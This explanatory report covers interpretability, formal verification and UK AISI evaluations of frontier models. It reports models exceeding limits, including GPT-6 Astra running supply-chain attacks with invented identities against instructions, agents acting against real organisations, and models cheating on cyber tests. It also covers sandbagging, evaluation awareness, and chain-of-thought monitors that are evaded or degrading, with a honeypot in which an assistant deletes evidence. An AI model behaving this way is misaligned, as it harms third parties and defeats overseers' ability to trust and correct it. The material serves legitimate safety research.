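# Interpretability and formal verification as research programmes for government AI safety work

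## What interpretability and formal verification are

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as a formal model describes it, meets a stated requirement in every case the model covers. Interpretability developed within machine learning, while formal verification is older and comes from logic and computer science. Evaluators usually assess an advanced AI system by giving it tasks and recording what it does, which leaves open what it would do on tasks nobody tried. Both fields matter to governments because reading the system's internal computation, or proving a theorem about it, would leave less to guesswork.

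### Numbers that nobody wrote

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and other programmers can read it. The models behind ChatGPT and its competitors are neural networks, which developers train instead. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, with a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, each of which sets how strongly one node affects another. Developers choose the arrangement of the layers and a training procedure, which runs the network on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, repeating this an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with expert nominees from over 30 countries, contrasts this with software engineering because the network learns from data, without hand-written instructions (Bengio,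 Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Developers do not write a model's parameters by hand, and nobody can usually say what a given parameter is for. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that training produces.

When a user types a question, the system turns the text into lists of numbers, and each layer computes new lists from the previous ones until the last layer produces an answer. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The weights are like the formulas in a spreadsheet, which stay fixed, and the activations are like the values in the cells, which change with every new input. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out all of its activations exactly, but a person reading them can't tell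 what they mean.

The distinction between a model and a system will matter for proofs. A model is the network itself, and a system is the product around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components, many of them conventional software.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers do roughly three kinds of thing with a network, and the kinds differ a good deal in how much they prove.

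Interpretability researchers record a model's activations on many inputs and look for patterns that correlate with something of interest. They often do this by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to distinguish, for example, honest answers from deceptive ones. Because the method relies on correlation, the probe may detect something else. If the deceptive answers in the training examples were also longer, or came mostly from role-play, it may have learned to detect length or role-play instead. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

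Researchers also change some of a model's activations while it runs and watch whether its behaviour changes. This is called steering when the aim is to strengthen or weaken a particular concept. If the behaviour changes, those activations play some causal part in it. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it does not show how the rest of the network uses those activations.

Researchers sometimes try to explain how a network works, which is the most ambitious of the three tasks. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: take the network apart, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. They set a demanding standard for understanding a network. A person should be able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

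A good example of success comes from clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. Researchers trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on such sums, and it learned to do them correctly by a method that none of them had in mind. They understood only afterwards that it used a Fourier transform strategy, representing numbers as angles around a circle and adding the angles.

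That network was tiny and its task had a clean mathematical structure. Larger models are hard even to break into meaningful parts, because the obvious unit, the single artificial neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated features at once. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find components that people can label more easily. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that research has so far analysed only toy models or small fragments of larger networks. It also raises a problem that seems more serious than scale, which is that the field has no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful to what the network computes. A satisfying explanation may therefore be an artefact of the researcher's expectations.

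*Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, reports that some developers have begun to supplement their safety evaluations with interpretability and to monitor models' internal states at run time. It also says it is unclear how well the newer techniques compete with simple baselines, including ones that don't use the model's internals. An interpretability result is an empirical finding, and its strength depends on how researchers checked it.

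### Formal verification

Proof is a different sort of evidence. For example, a program that computes the absolute value of a number drops any minus sign. It has two branches, one that returns $x$ if $x \geq 0$ and one that returns $-x$ otherwise.

A tester tries −3, 0 and 5 and gets back 3, 0 and 5, which are all correct. But there are infinitely many numbers, and a program that went wrong only at 7 would have passed the same test.

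Suppose the requirement is that, for every real number $x$, the output is nonnegative and equals either $x$ or $-x$. The proof has two cases.

- If $x \geq 0$, the program returns $x$. That is not negative, by assumption, and it is equal to $x$.
- If $x < 0$, the program returns $-x$. Since $x$ lies below zero, $-x$ lies above it, and the output is equal to $-x$.

Every real number falls under one case or the other, so the requirement holds for all of them, 7 included.

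This small example contains the parts of any formal verification. The two-branch function on the real numbers is the formal model, a mathematical description of the program. The sentence about outputs becomes the specification once somebody writes it in a precise, machine-readable form. The two cases are the proof. The last part is the proof checker, a small trusted program that confirms that each step is valid, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

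Things can go wrong at each of these points. Suppose the specification had required only that the output never be negative. A program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy it, and the proof would be correct. Freer and Subramanian (2026) call this specification risk in *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture on the Lean proof software. No checker can remove this risk, because a checker compares the proof with the stated theorem, and the file does not contain the intention behind that theorem.

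The formal model can mislead too. The proof above concerns real numbers, but computers do not store real numbers. In a common format for whole numbers, the lowest value is −2,147,483,648 and the highest is 2,147,483,647, so the lowest has no positive counterpart. In the programming language Java, the standard absolute-value function returns that lowest value unchanged, still negative. The proof is correct, but its model of numbers differs slightly from the machine's. Serious verification projects state such gaps openly. For example, the operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked proof that programs cannot read data without permission, and that proof explicitly excludes information leaked through the timing of operations.

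The proof itself is less of a worry than one might expect, because a program checks it. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking a finished one is routine. Freer and Subramanian compare a proof to a certificate in cryptography, which may be hard to produce but which anyone can check quickly, and whose validity is enough to establish the claim. The proof can therefore come from an unreliable source, such as a student or a language model prone to making things up, because a bad proof will fail the check. Lean's reference checker is about 8,000 lines of code, and other people have written independent checkers to compare it against. The checker itself must still be trusted. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, describes the goal as "not to abolish trust, but to concentrate it" in code small enough to inspect.

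The method has also been useful outside mathematics. Amazon Web Services uses a program called Cedar to decide what each user is allowed to do. Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and tried to prove things about it. According to Freer and Subramanian, this exposed four bugs that testing had missed, each found when a step in a proof failed.

### Three things a proof can be about

The phrase "formally verified AI" can refer to three quite different achievements, and success with one implies very little about the others. An AI agent that reads and answers a company's email can illustrate the differences.

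The first possible target is the network. Here the theorem would be that, for every input in some defined set, the model's output has a certain property. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem. Let $N$ be the network, let $P$ describe the inputs under consideration, and let $Q$ describe the outputs that must not occur. The verifier has to settle whether

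$$\exists x : P(x) \land Q(N(x)),$$

that is, whether any input in the set leads to a forbidden output. If no such input exists, the network is safe in that respect across the whole set, including the inputs that no tester thought of. The same paper concedes that all existing verifiers can cope only with relatively small networks, far below the size of a modern general-purpose model. Bigger computers and better algorithms might help with that. It is less obvious what would help with writing $Q$. For ordinary programs there are natural requirements, such as that the program eventually stops, but *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that it may be unclear what correctness even means for a network. Nobody has a formula for "a misleading email".

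A second target is the ordinary software around the network. The email agent reaches the mail server only through conventional code, which passes along its requests, checks permissions and keeps a log. One can write down requirements for such code, for instance that no message leaves the company without a recorded approval. A proof that the code meets this requirement can hold whatever the network does, because it treats the network as a source of arbitrary requests, so nobody has to understand the model. Singapore AISI accordingly names AI-written code, scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it act) and containment measures as things to which formal proof could apply, but holds that present methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The proof in the email example is limited to whether an approval was recorded, so it would still hold if a manager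 approved a message that turned out to be fraudulent.

The third target is the physical or social effects of the system's actions, such as whether the email does any harm, which is what people mostly care about. A proof about effects depends on a world model, a formal description of the environment the system acts in. Physics supplies much of that description for a robot arm in a cage, but the environment for email includes the people who read it. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the unforeseen consequences of AI fall on the human social world as much as on the physical one, so a world model that leaves out people will miss a large part of them. Even for the physical world, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still challenging to construct.

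Formal verification always involves a mathematical proof, but the word "verification" is also used in two senses that do not. Singapore AISI applies it to any attempt to assess whether a system meets its specification, including interpretability and red-teaming, where people attack a system to find its faults. In arms control and diplomacy, it means checking that a party keeps to an agreement, and writers on AI governance use it that way when they discuss computer chips that could provide evidence of who is running what.

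### AI safety institutes and the language of testing

In 2023 the British government set up the first state body for the safety of advanced AI, the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its purpose was to keep sudden progress in AI from catching Britain and the rest of the world off guard. The case for a public body was that AI companies were doing most of the testing of the most advanced systems themselves, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge about weapons or national security, which only governments hold.

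The institute was set up to evaluate systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It is not a regulator, does not declare systems safe and is not responsible for decisions to release them. Today the AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release and briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

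What an institute can learn about a model depends first on its level of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also includes the weights or activations, which most interpretability work requires. The developer of a closed commercial model decides whether to grant it. Singapore AISI reports an academic consensus that deeper access allows better scrutiny and can be provided securely, but practice lags behind.

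Testers also need elicitation, which is the prompting, tooling or extra training that brings out a model's full capability. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. More generally, the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

A test can also fall short because of the model being tested. A model may sandbag, which means concealing its true capabilities during an evaluation. It may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that notices the test may still do its best, but its results are harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. According to Singapore AISI, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being in a test that the testing organisation Apollo Research concluded that its evaluations could not offer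 reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

Developers can combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The email agent's safety case might cite a theorem for the claim that unapproved messages cannot leave the company, and probe results for the claim that the model is not trying to deceive the approver. The strength of this evidence would depend on the quality of the theorem's formal model and specification, and on how well the probe had been tested.

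## What a government tester has to decide: the UK institute's evaluations of 2026

UK AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model, so its test results matter only if they change what somebody else does. A developer might add safeguards or delay a launch. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, might tell them to patch their systems faster. Both work to deadlines that evaluators do not control, so a rigorous answer that arrives a year late is not much use to them. In 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and nearly everything it published about them came from observing the models' behaviour and reading their written reasoning.

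### Breaking into practice networks

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports the company's claim that the model was too powerful for general release. Most outsiders could not tell whether this was a sober warning or good marketing. According to *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, UK AISI received early access and had to find out whether the model was a step change in hacking ability and, if so, where the risk lay. The institute had run cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models.

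Some of the tests were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The rate is an average over five runs, each allowed up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

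UK AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and requires a 32-step attack, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding three times, and it averaged 22 steps across its attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

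UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access. The test ranges had no human defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say how it would perform against a well-defended organisation. The model's results were still improving when the token budget ran out, so the tests had not reached the limit of its ability.

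This answer was out of date within weeks. Shah reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the newest models then exceeded that trend too, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

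UK AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges. It spent five months on one called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with encrypted internal traffic, software that watches each machine for intrusions, and no deliberately planted attack route. The models started on an attacker's machine without login credentials and had to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research part of the network. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password that attackers can sometimes use in its place.

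UK AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut one more short (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

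The caveats are substantial. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and UK AISI had disabled one of the Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models access to protected internal services from the start, when they should have had to gain it themselves.

The NCSC acted on the results anyway. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against reading them as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but he pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists his advice, which includes fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and taking old systems offline if their owners cannot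 patch or monitor them. Haigh acknowledged that the advice was not new but said it had become more urgent. It holds whether the true success rate is 75% or 100%. The results came three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra, too late to inform it.

### What a handful of runs can establish

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but the uncertainty is large. One standard way to express it is to find the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The lower end is the rate $p$ at which three or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time:

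$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}=0.025.$$

Solving this gives about 7%. The upper end, about 65%, is the rate at which three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The same calculation gives the intervals for the other results, including the two completions in ten attempts that Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

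| Range | Model | Full completions | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

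These samples are enough to show that a model can do something at all, since a single genuine success establishes that, but they are much weaker evidence for ranking models. If the April and May versions of Mythos Preview both had a true success rate of 45% on The Last Ones, they would still differ by three or more successes by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also includes progress made in failed runs.

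Small differences between capture-the-flag scores also call for caution. Digital Watch gives 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, a gap of less than three points. But UK AISI had published a score of 73% for Mythos Preview in April, more than four points above Digital Watch's figure, perhaps because the tasks or settings had changed.

More runs would help. About 80 would be enough to estimate a rate near 30% to within ten percentage points. At the median price of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, they would cost roughly $34,000, a tiny part of the institute's budget. UK AISI has also released a tool, optstop, which keeps a test running where the uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. But all of those runs would be attacks on the same network. For judging how a model fares against company networks in general, the sample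 here is only three networks, none of them chosen at random, and each new one takes months to build.

Testers also have to check that the successes are genuine. UK AISI reported on its blog in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model that captures a flag may not have solved the problem as intended.

Testers need many runs to show that a failure is rare. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a system that handled a million requests a day. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs, so ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate would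 take about three million clean runs.

### The same model in two temptations

Even three million clean runs would cover only situations like the ones in the test. Two evaluations of GPT-6 Astra illustrate this. OpenAI describes both in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model on 3 September.

OpenAI ran the first test itself. It took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and added a second vulnerable service, outside the assigned target, which a model could attack to get the answer if it could not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this service in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned in the same document that this result did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in other settings.

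Before Astra's release, UK AISI tested it on a simulated hacking challenge. The challenge was difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and somebody seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. The connection was fake, and other language models produced the responses. Astra wrote malicious code for open-source software unrelated to the task and invented identities to deceive the software's maintainers. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust.

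According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra therefore did much worse than Sol in UK AISI's test, whereas Sol did much worse in OpenAI's. Anyone who had seen only one of the two tests would have formed the wrong idea of which model to worry about, even after another 10,000 runs of that test.

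The rate also depended heavily on the instructions. In the system card, Astra's figure is 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions did not mention internet access. When UK AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, the figure fell to 2 of 500. Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains why 12% and 29.2% differ. Rewording the instructions changed the rate thirtyfold, and real users word theirs differently, so it is hard to say what Astra's "true" rate of misbehaviour would be.

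### When the model suspects a test

In its written reasoning, Astra often considered that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. The result would be much less alarming if the model attacked only when it knew that nobody could get hurt, but UK AISI doesn't think anyone can assume this. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then took real harmful actions.

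Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, and on two of those days it could run the model at high volume and read its reasoning. Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort setting and in 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest setting.

In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do. By the rule of three above, the failure rate with that explanation is below about 0.015%. But Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of the evaluation awareness and the short testing period. More runs reduce sampling error, but they can't show how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

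OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and Sol, using another model to simulate software tools' responses. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, but it expressed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so the improvement in that setting probably doesn't come from the suspicions Astra wrote down. The check could not detect suspicions Astra didn't express. A tester with access to the model's activations can try to suppress its recognition that it is being evaluated, which an outside tester with only a chat interface cannot do.

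Making the tests more realistic is difficult. In April, UK AISI described putting an open-source AI agent in a sealed environment on its research platform and taking steps to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. UK AISI used to test cyber capabilities under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a routine evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute then began building live monitoring and controls on internet access to block malicious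 agents. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer but probably makes a test easier for models to recognise.

### Written reasoning as a fading source of evidence

Most evidence about evaluation awareness comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. Companies also monitor models by having a second model read this reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. This works only while models write out their important reasoning in a form that others can follow.

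On 21 May 2026 UK AISI published a report under the title *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, on how well today's oversight would survive advances in capability and how it might degrade. Its tests of Astra a few months later put numbers on some of the changes:

- Astra could do much more without writing anything down. UK AISI estimated the length of mathematics problem, in human working time, that the model solves half the time with no written reasoning. This came to 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.
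- Astra had more control over what it wrote. Told to follow some constraint in its reasoning, it complied in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol. The control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.
- Its reasoning was more compressed, with more phrases of unclear meaning, though people could generally still understand it.

Ordinary users of OpenAI's interface see summaries of the reasoning, but up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. UK AISI had intended to use such summaries to monitor its own cyber evaluations.

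None of this shows that Astra hides its intentions in normal use. UK AISI did not test whether the model successfully evades monitors and made no claim about how easy it is to monitor overall. OpenAI did test this, mostly by telling the model to evade monitoring. When it instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor with access only to the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the affected answers, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions were far better at catching overt sabotage, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Still, if future models show similar declines, OpenAI expects that it would soon be much less confident of detecting many forms of misbehaviour. It says it is investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations.

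### Who may look inside

Monitoring activations requires access that only the developer can grant, unless the model's weights are public. Government testers in Britain and the United States depend on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes some of the results. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate users on websites where they had logged in.

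This work is useful, and a company has good reason to welcome it, but a tester working under a voluntary agreement can't insist on more time or deeper access. UK AISI tested how easily others could monitor Astra in what the system card calls "a limited amount of testing time". It could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent, and those bear most directly on whether monitors would work in practice.

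Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (an API is the interface through which other programs use a model) and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026.

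The article does not mention weights or activations, so a request for them would have to rely on the broader phrase about technical means. The Act also does not require a general-purpose model to pass a government evaluation before release. The Commission therefore has a stronger right of access than UK AISI, but that right is meant for supervising companies and may not provide access in time for a launch.

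Anyone can study the internals of a model whose weights are public. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government laboratory can therefore do white-box research on fairly capable systems without asking permission. It would still have to show that its methods work on the newest closed models, which worry officials most.

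### A yardstick for the other cases

Interpretability and formal verification have to improve on this kind of testing, or at least add to it. Four questions help compare them.

A government tester has to consider which decision the evidence informs. The Zero Energy results supported specific advice from the NCSC to British organisations. A finding about a model's inner workings may be more interesting scientifically but give officials and developers nothing to do differently.

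The timing of the evidence also matters. UK AISI had its supply-chain findings ready for Astra's system card on launch day, but the Zero Energy results came three months later. Mythos Preview improved noticeably within about a month of its first evaluation, so a method that takes a year to apply to one model will produce results for an obsolete version.

A tester also has to consider what access a method needs. UK AISI's tests of Astra required a version with its safeguards off, and some also required its full written reasoning. Most interpretability methods need the model's weights or activations, which these tests did not require.

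Finally, the results of behavioural testing are hard for outsiders to check. An independent group could not simply repeat UK AISI's runs, because the public versions of OpenAI's models have safeguards against hacking, and it would also need the same simulated network, including the router mistake. Outsiders therefore largely have to trust the institute's account. A formal proof has a clear advantage here because anyone can rerun the proof checker, though whether the theorem fits the real system remains a matter of judgement.

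## How developers examine a model's internal states before release

UK AISI had to judge GPT-6 Astra mostly by what it did and wrote. A model's developer can also examine its internal states, because it holds the weights and can record every activation during a test. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such an examination, which the company believed was the first of a leading language model before release.

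The examination combined linear probes, sparse autoencoders and steering. All three work on the list of activations at some point in the network, written $h$ in the formulas below. One can picture this list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Most of this work assumes that concepts such as "fiction" or "danger" correspond to particular directions in that space.

### Linear probes

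A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold $\tau$:

$$w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d > \tau.$$

Suppose a network had only three activations, with values 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 1, 0.5 and −2. The weighted sum would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the probe would raise an alarm with a threshold of 0.3 but not with a threshold of 1.

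To find the weights, researchers collect labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and record the model's activations on each. They then usually apply logistic regression, a standard statistical method that converts the total into a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h-\tau)}},$$

where $w\cdot h$ is short for the weighted sum above. The method adjusts $w$ and $\tau$ until $p$ is high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. The model itself stays as it was. A finished probe costs one weighted sum per reading, so a company can afford to run it on everything its model does.

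If the probe also works on fresh examples, the activations must contain information that separates the two groups, but the model may not use it. For example, when a model adds up the prices in a French email, a probe could probably recover the language from its activations, although the language doesn't affect the sum. A probe also needs labelled examples, so developers can't train one for a problem they haven't thought of.

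### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites $h$ as a mixture of components, each with its own direction $d_i$. It first computes how strongly each component is present, setting negative values to zero, and then adds the components up to make a copy $\hat h$ of the original activations:

$$f = \max(0,\; W h + b), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to make the following quantity as small as possible:

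$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, which is large when the copy is poor. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which grows with every component in use, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $\lambda$ is zero, the autoencoder can make a good copy by using thousands of components at once, too many for anyone to read. If $\lambda$ is too large, it uses only a handful and the copy is bad.

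People then work out what each component stands for. They look at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes the model more likely to produce, and write a short label. A language model often does the labelling because there can be many components.

The penalty makes the autoencoder understate the strength of every component. For a single component with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of $a$, training chooses the estimate $f$ that minimises $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is $f=a-\lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced such distortions in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the choice of components from the estimate of their strengths.

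A more worrying possibility is that the network doesn't use the components the autoencoder finds. An accurate reconstruction doesn't rule this out, because many different sets of components can add up to the same vector. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

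### Steering

To steer a model, researchers pick a direction $v$ and replace $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens whatever $v$ represents, and a negative one weakens it. The direction $v$ may come from a sparse autoencoder or from a pair of contrasting prompts. Anthropic computed one direction by taking the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracting those at the end of "The following is a real scenario". This cancels most of what the two sentences share, so the remainder should represent the difference between fiction and reality.

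Ablation is a variant that removes exactly as much of the direction as is present:

$$h' = h - \frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v.$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4). Steering with $\alpha=-5$ gives (−2, 4), making the component along $v$ negative instead of zero. If researchers steer a model hard away from "fiction", it may therefore treat everything as unusually real rather than merely stop suspecting fiction.

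Steering can give causal evidence, which a probe can't. But almost any direction will change a model's behaviour if it is added strongly enough, so the experiment needs comparison runs with irrelevant directions. The chosen direction may also combine two concepts. Even with these problems ruled out, the result shows how the model behaves in a state that it might never enter by itself.

### Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicions

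Anthropic began with a general search for changes during post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of an intermediate version of Sonnet 4.5, then compared an early version of the model with the final one, component by component. On tests of misconduct, several of the ten components that strengthened most had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". For one set of tests, Anthropic measured the components only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so they could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

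Sonnet 4.5 often made such remarks, and it rarely misbehaved in the runs where it did. Setting those runs aside and judging the model on the rest would work only if the model always mentioned its suspicions, and the autoencoder results suggested that it might not.

The company therefore tried to suppress the suspicion itself. It chose 14 directions, ten from the autoencoder and four from contrasting prompts, and steered the model away from each in turn. The main test used 100 honeypots, invented situations in which a model could do something wrong and apparently get away with it. In one, an assistant that has leaked company secrets learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it can delete the evidence without the deletion being logged.

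| Test | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misbehaved, without steering | Misbehaved, with suspicion suppressed | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | not stated |

Steering along each of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. The effect on misconduct was less consistent, and most directions produced either no misconduct or a rate between 1% and 5%. Anthropic also steered along ten randomly chosen autoencoder components. These reduced mentions of tests by less and led to no misconduct, which is evidence against the idea that any strong steering would have had the same effect. The control is imperfect because Anthropic matched the strength of the random steering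 to that of the other autoencoder components, not to that of the directions from contrasting prompts.

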